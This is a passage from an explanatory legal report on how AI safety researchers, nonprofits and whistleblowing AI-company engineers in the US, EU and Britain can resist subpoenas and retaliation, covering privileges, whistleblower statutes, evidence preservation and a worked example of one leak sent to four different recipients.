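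The Fifth Circuit put that order on hold in *X Corp. v. Media Matters for America* (2024). The judges called Media Matters's defiance puzzling but did not decide whether it had lost the privilege. The Supreme Court's donor cases concern demands by the state, and the judges also left open whether the privilege applies against a private company such as X. *Perry* recognises the privilege between private parties in the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Media Matters*, a page about the brief it filed for Media Matters, argues that the Fifth Circuit's own earlier decisions do too.

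Instead, the Fifth Circuit relied on the ordinary rules of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties gather evidence. X said it needed the donor information to show Media Matters's links to Texas, how Media Matters had paid for the article and whether it had profited. The judges doubted that any of this required naming every donor, including those who gave little. They also quoted Musk's threat to pursue "anyone funding that organization", which made the donors' fear of harassment easy to believe.

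That ruling applied only until another panel of judges could hear the full appeal. At the hearing in February 2025, the judges asked how donors' names could help prove X's case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Questions X's Need For Watchdog's Donor Lists*. They do not appear to have decided the appeal. The lawsuit has continued, and in April 2026 the trial judge ordered Media Matters to give X employee lists and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). An AI watchdog might have more to fear from a demand for editorial records than from a demand for its donor list, because records of how it prepared a report could show who helped with it.

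Fisher also rejected the Proposition 8 campaign's argument that requiring any privilege log was unconstitutional. A small group that claims the associational privilege therefore has to search its files and list what it is withholding, even if its claim is certain to succeed. It can ask the judge to let it describe documents by category, so that the log doesn't identify anyone.

### Relevance, proportionality and undue burden

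The rules that helped Media Matters are available to everybody. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. A judge considers, among other things, how important the material is and whether the burden of producing it outweighs the likely benefit. Rule 45, as published by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, requires a judge to quash or modify a subpoena that imposes an undue burden.

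A recipient has to support this objection with facts, such as how many accounts someone would have to search, how long that would take and what it would cost as a share of the group's budget. Troutman advises recipients to show that the company could get the same material from a party to the lawsuit, and to have a compromise ready. The Midas Project, for example, might have offered to give a sworn statement that it had received no money from Musk and to let the judge check its list of funders privately.

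Judges often settle a dispute on these grounds because they prefer to avoid constitutional questions they don't need to answer. The Fifth Circuit gave this reason in a case where Rule 26 was enough to decide the request and the First Amendment argument was only a few rushed pages. These grounds also spare the recipient an argument about whether it counts as press.

The judge in the main lawsuit can also block discovery on whole subjects. In August 2025, a magistrate judge in the case between Musk and OpenAI postponed further discovery into Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and any part that Meta and Mark Zuckerberg played in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI had also asked the San Francisco Foundation about Meta and Zuckerberg. The foundation could have cited this ruling against those questions without claiming privilege.

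The obvious weakness of these protections is the legal cost of using them. James Grimmelmann, a Cornell law professor, told Field that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees. He compared OpenAI's subpoenas to Musk's lawsuits against nonprofits that criticised X.

These rules also protect a source's name poorly. A proportionality objection works well against a request for every document about OpenAI's structure, but it is weak against a request for one name, which takes seconds to write down and is plainly relevant in a lawsuit over a leak. The recipient's remaining argument would be that the company could get the name more conveniently elsewhere, such as from its own access logs, because Rule 26 also requires judges to limit discovery in that case. This limit is weaker than the similar requirement in *Zerilli* to look elsewhere first, because the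 company doesn't have to exhaust every reasonable alternative.

### The source's own right to speak anonymously

The First Amendment also protects anonymous speech. This right belongs to the speaker, so an engineer could use it herself if she posted about a failed safety test under a pseudonym. Her employer would typically sue an unnamed "Doe" defendant and subpoena the website or internet provider for the account details. She could then hire a lawyer to move to quash the subpoena without revealing her identity.

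Many courts follow a test from *Dendrite International v. Doe No. 3*, which a New Jersey appeals court decided in 2001. Dendrite, a software company, wanted Yahoo to identify someone who had criticised its accounting on a message board. The court said that a company in this position must:

1. Try to notify the anonymous speaker, for instance by posting on the same message board, and allow time for a response.
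2. Identify the exact statements it is suing over.
3. Produce enough evidence to support every element of its claim.
4. Persuade the judge that the strength of its case and its need for the name outweigh the speaker's right to anonymity.

Dendrite failed at the third step because it had no good evidence that the posts had harmed it.

California's version comes from *Krinsky v. Doe 6* (2008). Lisa Krinsky, the president of a drug-testing company, wanted to identify a man who had insulted her on a Yahoo message board. The California Court of Appeal also required notice and evidence for each element of the claim, but it considered *Dendrite*'s final balancing step unnecessary. It reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect a statement if there is evidence that it is libellous. Krinsky lost because no reasonable reader would have taken the crude insults as statements of fact.

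Both tests are good at stopping weak libel suits, but an employer can sue over a leak for breach of a confidentiality agreement even if the information is true. On the day it decided *Dendrite*, the same New Jersey court ruled the other way in *Immunomedics v. Doe*. An anonymous poster who seemed to be an employee had written that Immunomedics, a biotechnology company, was running out of products in Europe. The company produced evidence that its employees had signed confidentiality agreements, and the court allowed it to find out who the poster was.

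An AI company could probably make a similar case against an engineer who posted internal test results, but to prove that the results were confidential, it would more or less have to admit that they were real. A company that has publicly denied failing a safety test may not want to do that, even in a sealed filing. Under *Dendrite*, the engineer could also argue at the fourth step that the public interest in knowing about the danger outweighs the breach. She would have less room for that argument under *Krinsky*, but she could still argue that her contract can't lawfully forbid some disclosures.

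Courts protect anonymous speakers more strongly when nobody is suing them. In *Doe v. 2TheMart.com* (2001), a company wanted to identify people who had criticised it online, but only to get evidence for a shareholder lawsuit. A federal court in Seattle refused. The company had to show that it was acting in good faith, that the names related to a core claim or defence, that they were directly and materially relevant to it, and that it couldn't get the information elsewhere. This test could help an engineer who posted anonymously about a company that was suing someone else.

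These cases all began with public posts. An engineer who speaks privately to a researcher has told him who she is and hasn't published anything, so it is uncertain whether a judge would apply the same tests. Her argument would be stronger if the researcher had quoted her as an anonymous employee. She would also have to learn of the subpoena in time to challenge it. The company has no reason to notify her if it doesn't know who she is, so a researcher who receives a subpoena should tell his source as soon as he can, preferably through a lawyer.

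### Searches for unpublished material

None of these protections would stop federal agents who arrive with a search warrant. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the Supreme Court held that police could search a student newspaper's office for photographs of a violent demonstration, even though nobody at the paper was a suspect. Congress responded with the Privacy Protection Act of 1980, which makes officers use a subpoena in most such cases. A subpoena gives the recipient time to find a lawyer and challenge it in court.

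The Act covers an unusually wide range of people, protecting anyone who officers reasonably believe intends to distribute "a newspaper, book, broadcast, or other similar form of public communication". In 1993 a federal court in Texas awarded about $51,000 to Steve Jackson Games, a publisher of role-playing games, after the Secret Service seized computers containing a draft of its next book. A safety researcher preparing a public report would have a good claim to protection, and a nonprofit that has published many reports on its website would have a stronger one.

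The Act is also less strict about timing than the intent-to-publish test. It protects documents that a person holds in connection with a purpose to publish, so it would probably cover a researcher's old technical messages with an engineer once the researcher decided to write about them.

Several exceptions weaken this protection. Officers may search if they have probable cause to believe that the person holding the material committed the crime under investigation. They usually can't use this exception if the crime is only receiving or possessing the material, but they can if the material includes classified or national defence information. They may also search to prevent death or serious injury. For documents other than the publisher's own work, they may search if they have reason to think that a subpoena would lead someone to destroy the evidence, and disappearing messages could help them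 argue this.

The case of Tim Burke, a Florida journalist, shows the importance of the suspect exception. After a tip from a source, Burke used publicly available demonstration credentials to find unaired footage of the musician Ye making antisemitic remarks in a Fox News interview. In May 2023 federal agents searched his home newsroom and took nearly all his electronic equipment. Prosecutors later charged him with 14 felonies, including conspiracy, computer fraud and wiretapping, but a judge dismissed the wiretapping charges.

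On September 22, 2026, Burke sued over another set of searches, in which agents secretly obtained months of emails, messages and files from his Google and Twitter accounts in 2023. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *DOJ’s secret search of journalist’s accounts omitted press law*, prosecutors never told the judges who approved the warrants about the Privacy Protection Act.

The government can argue that it had nothing to disclose, because Burke was a suspect and the exception applied. But a judge considers a warrant application without hearing from the person whose property the agents want to search. If prosecutors leave out the Act, nobody else is likely to mention it, and the judge can't ask whether the alleged crime was anything more than newsgathering. The account searches could raise another dispute, because the Act protects material that a publisher possesses, and the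 government might say that Google possessed the emails.

An AI researcher who only listens to an engineer, or accepts a document from her, is much safer legally than one who uses the engineer's password to look at an internal system. The second researcher may have committed a computer crime, which would make them a suspect.

Even a clear violation has limited consequences. The victim can sue for damages of at least $1,000 and may recover legal fees. But the Act doesn't let a court exclude the evidence from a trial, so if agents unlawfully found an engineer's name on a researcher's laptop, prosecutors could still use it against the engineer. The Act doesn't restrict private companies.

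### Certificates of Confidentiality

Federal law offers much stronger protection for some research. A Certificate of Confidentiality, which federal health agencies issue under the Public Health Service Act, forbids researchers from disclosing information that could identify the people they study. The ban applies in civil, criminal, legislative and other proceedings, and a company cannot overcome it by meeting a balancing test. Only the participant can consent to disclosure in court, so an engineer whose interview was covered would control the protection herself.

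A New York case shows how strong this kind of protection can be. In *People v. Newman* (1973), a witness to a murder thought she had seen the killer in the waiting room of a methadone clinic, and prosecutors subpoenaed photographs of patients who fitted the description. The clinic's director refused, and New York's highest court ruled for him under a predecessor of the current law.

Since Congress amended the law in 2016, researchers with federal funding have been entitled to a certificate of confidentiality if they collect identifiable, sensitive information. Researchers without federal funding can apply for one, but approval is discretionary. Information counts as identifiable if there is even a very small risk that someone could combine it with other data to work out who a participant was. A description of a meeting that only six engineers attended would plausibly qualify.

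Research on AI employees is harder to fit within the statute, which covers "biomedical, behavioral, clinical, or other research". The National Institutes of Health handles most applications, and when it hasn't funded a project, it looks for a connection to its health mission. A university study of how stress affects safety engineers' willingness to report problems would have a reasonable chance of approval, and so might a study of how people behave when managers dismiss their warnings. An investigation of whether a particular company released a dangerous model is about the company, and its interviews would look like journalism to most officials. The federal rules on research with human subjects expressly exclude journalism and oral history about specific individuals from their definition of research.

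A researcher who wants both kinds of protection faces an awkward choice about how to describe his work. To claim reporter's privilege, he should stress that he is gathering news about a named company, but to get a certificate, he should stress that he is studying people systematically and that the company's identity hardly matters.

A certificate also covers only what researchers collect for the approved study. It should protect a participant's account of a failed safety test if she gives it in a study interview about stress, but probably not if she mentions it at dinner a month later. Because the certificate holder may not disclose identifying information, a researcher who wanted to publish her account in detail might have to leave out the facts that made it convincing.

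### Which protections a small AI nonprofit is likely to use

For a nonprofit with a few staff, the first defense is the ordinary limits on discovery. They apply to broad subpoenas from companies, the kind of demand AI groups have received, and a lawyer can raise them in the first letter. The second is the associational privilege, which better protects donor lists and campaign plans and remains available after the company has narrowed its request. Claiming it requires sworn evidence and a privilege log, and a group outside the Ninth Circuit may first have to argue that the privilege applies between private parties.

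Anonymous-speech rights come third because the nonprofit can't count on them. They are most useful to a group that runs a public forum or publishes anonymous statements, and only if the speaker can pay a lawyer or find one who will work for free. The Privacy Protection Act is fourth. The searches it restricts are rare, but a group can easily prepare for one by stating on its website that it gathers information for publication, so that officers have reason to know the law applies.

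Certificates of confidentiality are the lowest priority for most groups, since few do research that would qualify. A nonprofit that works with a university on a study of AI employees should still ask about one before the first interview.

The order changes if the group cares only about keeping one engineer's name secret. A certificate would then be by far the best protection, for the few studies that can get one. The first two protections would do little against a company that is suing over the leak and asks only who supplied the information. The group might then do better never to learn the engineer's name. It could accept documents through a tip system that doesn't record who sent them, and check the contents independently. It would be harder to judge whether the tip was genuine, but the group could answer the subpoena truthfully without identifying her.

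## What the source risks even if the recipient stays silent

A researcher who never learns an engineer's name can't reveal it to a court, but the engineer's employer may still identify her. The company knows who could open the failed test results. It can search its own systems, question its staff and fire someone it suspects. Reporter's privilege only lets the recipient refuse a legal demand, so the engineer needs protection of her own. Whether American whistleblower laws protect her depends largely on whom she told.

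### What the company can do without a judge

An AI company normally owns the laptops, accounts and servers that its engineers use, and federal law generally allows it to read what they store there. Its records may show who opened or printed a test report and who emailed the researcher from a work account. If only six people opened the report, the company can start by interviewing them.

An employer has less power over a personal phone. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's private messages, but it makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. OpenAI, which reportedly checked three researchers' phones before firing them, could try to rely on that exception if it used what it saw only for the investigation. An engineer can refuse to unlock her phone, but if the request falls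 within the exception, section 980 doesn't stop the company from firing her for refusing.

The company doesn't have to prove its suspicions before firing a suspected source. Most private employees in the United States work at will, so an employer may dismiss them for any reason that no law or contract forbids. An employer could fire someone just for setting messages to disappear.

### Lawsuits, shares and non-disclosure agreements

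The company can also sue. For breach of contract, it has to show that the engineer promised to keep the information confidential and broke that promise. It might struggle to prove that news of a failed safety test caused it a measurable loss, but it could still ask a court to bar further disclosures, and she would have to pay a lawyer to defend her.

A trade secret claim depends on whether the leaked information was a trade secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* defines a trade secret as information that a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret and that has economic value because it is secret. A model's weights (the numbers that training produces) clearly qualify, but a failed test is more doubtful. The company could argue that rivals would learn from its mistakes, and the engineer could reply that secrecy mainly saved the company from embarrassment.

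The source may be more worried about her shares. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The terms would have barred departing employees from criticising OpenAI even using public facts. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

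Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a non-disclosure agreement against a legitimate whistleblower, but few employees can predict when. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found that sweeping agreements deter people even when they are unenforceable, because employees don't know they are unenforceable. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) addresses this with Rule 21F-17, which prohibits even imposing an agreement that impedes reports to the agency. One case under the rule in fiscal 2024 led to an $18 million penalty. The rule helps an engineer only if her information concerns a possible securities violation, such as a false statement to investors about a model's safety, and she takes it to the SEC.

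### Whom California lets an employee tell

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, covers employees in every industry. It forbids retaliation against those who report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. They may report to a public agency, the police, a public body holding an inquiry, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't cover contractors, or dangers that break no law.

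SB 53, California's AI safety law, partly filled the second gap in 2025 by adding section 1107.1 (reproduced by FindLaw). Under that section, frontier developers, the companies that have trained the largest models, may not retaliate against a "covered employee" for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The report may go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or another covered employee who can investigate. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean a few safety staff or, on a generous reading, anyone who works on information security.

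Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

If the engineer is a covered employee and her failed test showed that a model gives expert help with biological weapons, she can probably report this to the attorney general. If it showed that the model gives dangerous medical advice, she probably can't rely on the catastrophic-risk provision, however many people might follow the advice. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a risk of 49 deaths also seems to fall outside the provision.

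She may have a better route through the company's safety framework, which SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow. If the company promised in its framework not to release a model that failed this test, the release would violate SB 53, and any employee could report the violation under section 1102.5. An engineer who is worried about a release should therefore read the framework and check whether SB 53 covers her company before she decides whom to tell. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one.

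An employee who reports to a permitted recipient has fairly strong protection. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage her colleagues from speaking. SB 53 also bans contracts that prevent protected reports, an improvement on an early draft that LawAI criticised for banning "any rule, regulation, or policy" without mentioning contracts.

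The law requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, but LawAI notes that nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to identify the people who use it. Identifying them may be easy if only a few employees have access. The final law also omits contractors, whom the early draft covered. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that the fine print leaves out many job roles.

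Reporting to the attorney general doesn't protect a separate conversation with a researcher. If the engineer does both in the same week and the company fires her, it will say it fired her for talking to the researcher. It would still have to prove that, and California law presumes retaliation when an employer acts within 90 days of a protected report. But if the company has her messages to the researcher, it may well succeed.

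### New York and the federal bill

New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so an AI employee in New York depends on the state's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740. Section 740 is broader than California's law in some ways. It covers independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. The engineer with the medical-advice test could rely on that protection. Section 740 also covers reports of violations of law, which will include violations of the RAISE Act once it is in force. But the report must go to a supervisor or a public body, and an employee usually has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to the public body.

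A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would provide similar protection nationwide. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law related to AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, managers or colleagues with authority to act. A worker who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights.

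Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill on May 15, 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act includes its own version of the protections. None of these had become law as of August, the date of the latest detailed account.

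Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that a company could exploit the bill's phrase "failure to appropriately respond" by pointing to any response, however cosmetic, and claiming that the employee therefore had no protection. They also object that the bill leaves out people who work for outside evaluators. An Apollo Research employee who saw OpenAI hide a test result and told a regulator would have no protection against OpenAI, because OpenAI doesn't pay her.

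### Trade secrets and the immunity for whistleblowers

The laws above protect a worker against retaliation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects her from being sued or prosecuted for revealing a trade secret (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). She must reveal it "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, and "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also reveal a trade secret in a court document she files under seal.

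The immunity applies to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. An employee may also need time to establish that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the start because the employee had not yet shown that he took the documents solely to report a violation.

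The statute allows a disclosure to reach an official "directly or indirectly". An engineer could argue that she gave a file to a researcher so that he would pass it to the attorney general. That argument would be plausible if he did nothing else with the file. But to claim the First Amendment privilege, which is his best defence, he would have to show that he meant to inform the public when he received it. His evidence would suggest that she wasn't making a confidential report solely to the government, which could weaken her defence.

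| Law | Regulator | Manager | Lawyer | Press | Outside safety group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Labor Code section 1107.1) | Yes, the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| California Labor Code section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| RAISE Act (New York) | No provision; Labor Law section 740 covers public bodies | No provision; section 740 covers supervisors | No provision | No | No |
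| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Yes, and Congress | Yes | Not listed | No | No |
| 18 U.S.C. 1833(b) | Yes, in confidence | Not listed | Yes, in confidence | No | No, except perhaps as a route to an official |

Most of these laws don't list lawyers among the people who can receive a report, but this matters less because an engineer can generally ask her own lawyer for confidential advice, and the lawyer can help her report to someone the law does list. For most employees, a lawyer is the safest person outside the company to talk to first.

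### Whether the law should protect telling a safety group

Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote in a post that telling an outside safety group "is not protected by any law that I'm aware of" and probably shouldn't be protected. Nolan quoted the post in Fortune in October 2026.

He is correct about the laws in the table, but the US National Labor Relations Act provides a small exception. It protects employees who act together over their working conditions, even if they complain to outsiders. In *Misericordia Hospital v. NLRB* (1980), the Second Circuit upheld a ruling for a nurse whose hospital had fired her after she helped colleagues prepare a critical report for a private accreditation body. The report dealt with staffing as well as patient care. AI engineers who told METR that they had too few colleagues to test a model safely could make a similar argument, but one engineer who passed on a test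 result probably couldn't.

Bullock's post didn't explain why the law shouldn't go further, but LawAI had published possible reasons. If a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its employees. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it. LawAI suggested a law could protect only reports made to a government office able to handle them securely.

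The worry about hiring is an argument against a law with no limits, and it would be easy to write limits into the law. The worry about security is harder to answer, because a nonprofit with three staff probably can't protect a file about biological weapons as well as a competent government office could. Once the engineer has sent the file, nobody can take it back.

The best case on the other side appeared in July 2026, before Bullock wrote. Gitau and colleagues proposed that the federal bill should protect disclosure to "the press, to the research community, or to the general public" in any of three situations:

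1. The employee has already reported inside the company or to an authority, and nobody took adequate action within a reasonable time.
2. She reasonably believes there is an imminent and serious danger to public safety or health.
3. She reasonably believes that the normal channels would be futile, or would lead to retaliation or the concealment of evidence.

The provision would not cover classified information. Its proponents argue that without it, an employee must either keep using channels that have failed her or lose all protection. They also see it as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could keep innovating while their employees remained free to raise the alarm.

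They admit that this would be unprecedented in the United States. Ganz and Koch, two of the proposal's four authors, wrote in *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), published the same month, that for this reason they would not recommend protecting public disclosure. A lack of precedent may make a bill harder to pass, but it doesn't show that the protection would be harmful.

The disagreement depends largely on whether the official channels work. LawAI's own analysis of SB 53 gives some support to Gitau and colleagues. LawAI found that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a catastrophic risk if nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. An engineer could follow the statute exactly and send her report to an office that can neither check it nor act on it. Bullock's position would be much more convincing if governments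 had an office with technical staff and the power to delay a release.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), came out a week after Bullock's remarks appeared in Fortune. The three argue that under voluntary arrangements, a company shares what it wants and hides the rest. Two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The three writers' point is a strong argument for giving evaluators secure access, but a weaker one for letting each employee choose an outsider to tell. A legislature could allow some disclosure to outsiders by adding contracted evaluators to the list of permitted recipients, since the company has already trusted them with confidential material.

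### Public disclosure in Europe and Britain

The European Union already protects some public disclosures. Its 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in specified fields, and since August 2, 2026, that protection has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so an engineer in Dublin who saw her employer ignore a failed test might have a breach to report.

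She can normally report through an internal channel or to a public authority. Ganz and Koch note that the recipient must acknowledge her report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Authorities can take six months in justified cases. She may go public if she has reported to an authority and it hasn't taken appropriate action in time. She may do so immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or if reporting to the authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success. If she meets the conditions and reasonably believes the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach, the Directive also protects her from liability for revealing a trade secret.

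It isn't clear that these rules would protect her if she told one researcher in private. Under the Directive, public disclosure means making information "available in the public domain", which a Signal message to one person ordinarily doesn't do. But the preamble includes the media and civil society organisations among its examples of people to whom someone might make information public. An engineer who gives a test result to a safety nonprofit so that it can publish a warning therefore has a reasonable argument. Her argument would be much weaker if she told a friend at the nonprofit and asked him to keep it to himself.

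*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* uses a broader definition. It classifies disclosures by recipient and counts telling any actor outside the company and government as public disclosure. That makes sense as a way to sort recipients, but it doesn't bind a court interpreting the Directive. If a court took the narrow view, an engineer who quietly asked one specialist to check her work could have less protection than one who posted the same result on social media. Under the broad view, she would still have to meet the conditions for public disclosure, and an engineer who wants a second opinion before she reports anything often won't meet them.

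The Directive also doesn't cover lawful but dangerous conduct, and it would probably do little for an engineer who works in San Francisco under a California contract.

British law fits the private conversation better. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can disclose a danger to someone's health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. She can tell her employer, a lawyer or a regulator on an official list. She can also tell someone else if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and has a sufficient reason for not relying on the usual recipients, such as having already told her employer. It must also be reasonable to tell that person, and a tribunal has to consider who they are when deciding this. An engineer in London could argue that a specialist who had agreed to keep the details private was a more reasonable choice than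 a newspaper. Britain has had these rules since 1999, which should reassure American legislators considering something similar.

### Why the recipient may be safer than the source

A researcher who publishes what the engineer told him may have a First Amendment defence that the engineer lacks. The leading case began in 1993 with a pay dispute between a Pennsylvania school board and a teachers' union. An unknown person recorded a mobile phone call in which the union's president talked about blowing off the front porches of board members' homes. Someone left the tape in the mailbox of Jack Yocum, who ran a taxpayers' group that opposed the union. Yocum gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. The union president and the negotiator on the call sued both men under wiretapping laws.

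In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the First Amendment protected Jack Yocum, the head of a local taxpayers' group, and the media defendants who had disclosed an illegally recorded phone call. They had played no part in the recording, they had obtained the tape lawfully, and the call was about a matter of public concern. Justice John Paul Stevens expressly drew no distinction between Yocum and the media, so an advocacy group can rely on the decision as much as a newspaper can. The ruling did not protect the person who made the recording.

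But Stevens left open whether the same rule applies to trade secrets. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to stress that the case involved a threat of physical harm and that the speakers had little legitimate interest in keeping it private. A report that a company released a model capable of helping with biological weapons seems fairly close to those facts, while a description of the model's architecture is much further from them.

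Without a constitutional defence, the researcher could be liable under federal trade secret law, which covers someone who discloses a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that it came from a person with a duty to protect it. Anyone who talks to AI engineers knows they sign confidentiality agreements. The law also treats inducing someone to break such a duty as an improper way to get a secret, so the researcher is much safer listening to what the engineer volunteers than asking her to send the file. If he persuades her to break her contract, her employer might also sue him for interfering with it.

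Courts have reached different results when companies have tried to stop publication. In *Ford Motor Company v. Lane* (1999), a student had posted internal Ford documents on his website. A federal judge in Michigan thought he had probably violated the state's trade secrets law but refused to ban further publication, because the First Amendment strongly disfavours orders that stop speech in advance. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), the Supreme Court of California held that a judge could bar a man from posting code for unlocking DVDs if the code was a trade secret. The court thought the technical details were not a matter of public concern. An AI researcher would be in a better position than Bunner if they published the fact of a failed test, but not if they posted the training code.

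None of these decisions gives the engineer a defence to her employer's contract claim. Unlike Yocum and Vopper, she promised to keep the information secret. If the First Amendment protects the researcher from a damages claim, the engineer may be the only person the company can sue.

### Disappearing messages and the duty to keep evidence

Both the engineer and the researcher may want their messages to disappear. Using an automatic deletion timer is generally legal before any dispute begins. But a person who reasonably expects a lawsuit has a duty to preserve relevant evidence, and leaving the timer on can violate that duty.

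Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge can do when electronic evidence is permanently lost because a party to a case failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge can order measures to repair the harm. If the party meant to keep the evidence from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume it was unfavourable, or even decide the case against that party.

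In *FTC v. Noland* (2021), the operators of an alleged pyramid scheme began using Signal with automatic deletion soon after learning that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating them. They deleted the app before handing over their phones. A federal judge in Arizona allowed the agency to ask for an inference that the missing messages would have hurt the operators' case. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2020), a California lawsuit over self-driving car secrets, the judge entered a default against defendants who had destroyed evidence on a larger scale. Among other things, they had moved to an app with disappearing messages after he issued an injunction.

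If the engineer set her messages in March to delete after a week and nobody suspected a leak until June, the March messages are gone, and she probably did nothing wrong by losing them. Once the company's security team accuses her of leaking secrets, she should expect a lawsuit, so she should turn the timer off and keep the messages that remain. The researcher usually has no such duty while he is a bystander, but a subpoena creates one, and a threat to sue him can create one earlier. A federal investigation is more dangerous, because destroying records to obstruct it is a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years, even if prosecutors haven't sent a subpoena.

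The researcher can keep his messages and notes, claim reporter's privilege and let a judge decide whether he must hand them over. If he deletes them after a subpoena arrives, he may turn a reasonable claim of privilege into a case about destroying evidence.

The engineer may need the messages herself. If she claims that the company fired her for warning a manager, a record of that warning is her best evidence, and as a future plaintiff she has her own duty to preserve it. She should be careful about copying confidential files to a personal account, because the company could use that against her, as Unum did when its employee took documents. A lawyer can tell her what she may keep and can demand that the company preserve its own copies.

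## A worked example: the same leak to four different recipients

The following case is invented. An engineer at an AI company in San Francisco has a two-page memo about a new model. According to the memo, managers cut one test from 30 days to 5. The test checks whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon. One sentence in the memo also explains how the model stores its intermediate reasoning, which the company calls a trade secret. The engineer photographs the memo on her screen with her own phone and sends the photos to someone outside the company who has promised not to name her.

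She sends it to only one of these people, all of whom live in the Bay Area:

- A newsletter writer has covered AI companies every week for two years and lives on subscriptions. He publishes an article about the shortened test.
- A staff member of an advocacy group is interviewing AI company employees for one of the three or four reports the group publishes each year. He describes the shortened test in the report.
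- An independent safety researcher gets the memo because the engineer wants to know whether five days is long enough. Two months later he decides to write about it on a public forum.
- A contracted evaluator is testing another of the company's models. His agreement forbids him to publish confidential information without the company's consent. He mentions the shortened test in a draft that the company reviews.

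None of them reveals the design detail, but somebody at the company recognises a phrase from the memo. The company sues an unnamed defendant for misappropriating a trade secret and starts looking for the source. Its logs show that 400 employees opened the memo, but not who photographed it. The company takes sworn testimony from the 60 people who worked most closely on the test, and all deny leaking the memo. The engineer works on another team, so the company does not question her.

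The company then demands her name from the recipient, who is not a party to the lawsuit. The company may have sued in a California court under state law, or in federal court by adding a federal claim. Or prosecutors could take up the company's complaint and have a federal grand jury demand the name. Each cell in the table below gives the likely result, the fact that decides it, and how settled the law is.

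| Recipient | California court | Federal court | Federal grand jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter writer | Keeps the name secret. The newsletter comes out regularly. Mostly settled. | Probably has to name her. The company has made a serious search. The test is settled, but how a judge would apply it is not. | Has to name her. Prosecutors are acting in good faith. Settled. |
| Advocacy group's staff member | Probably keeps the name secret. The group's reports form a series. Unsettled. | Probably has to name her. The company has made a serious search. Unsettled. | Has to name her. Prosecutors are acting in good faith. Settled. |
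| Safety researcher | Probably has to name her. He had no publication when he got the memo. Little tested. | Probably has to name her. He did not mean to publish when he got the memo. The rule is settled, but not when newsgathering begins. | Has to name her. Prosecutors are acting in good faith. Settled. |
| Contracted evaluator | Probably has to name her. He had agreed not to publish confidential information. No known case. | Probably has to name her. He had agreed not to publish confidential information. No known case. | Has to name her. Prosecutors are acting in good faith. Settled. |

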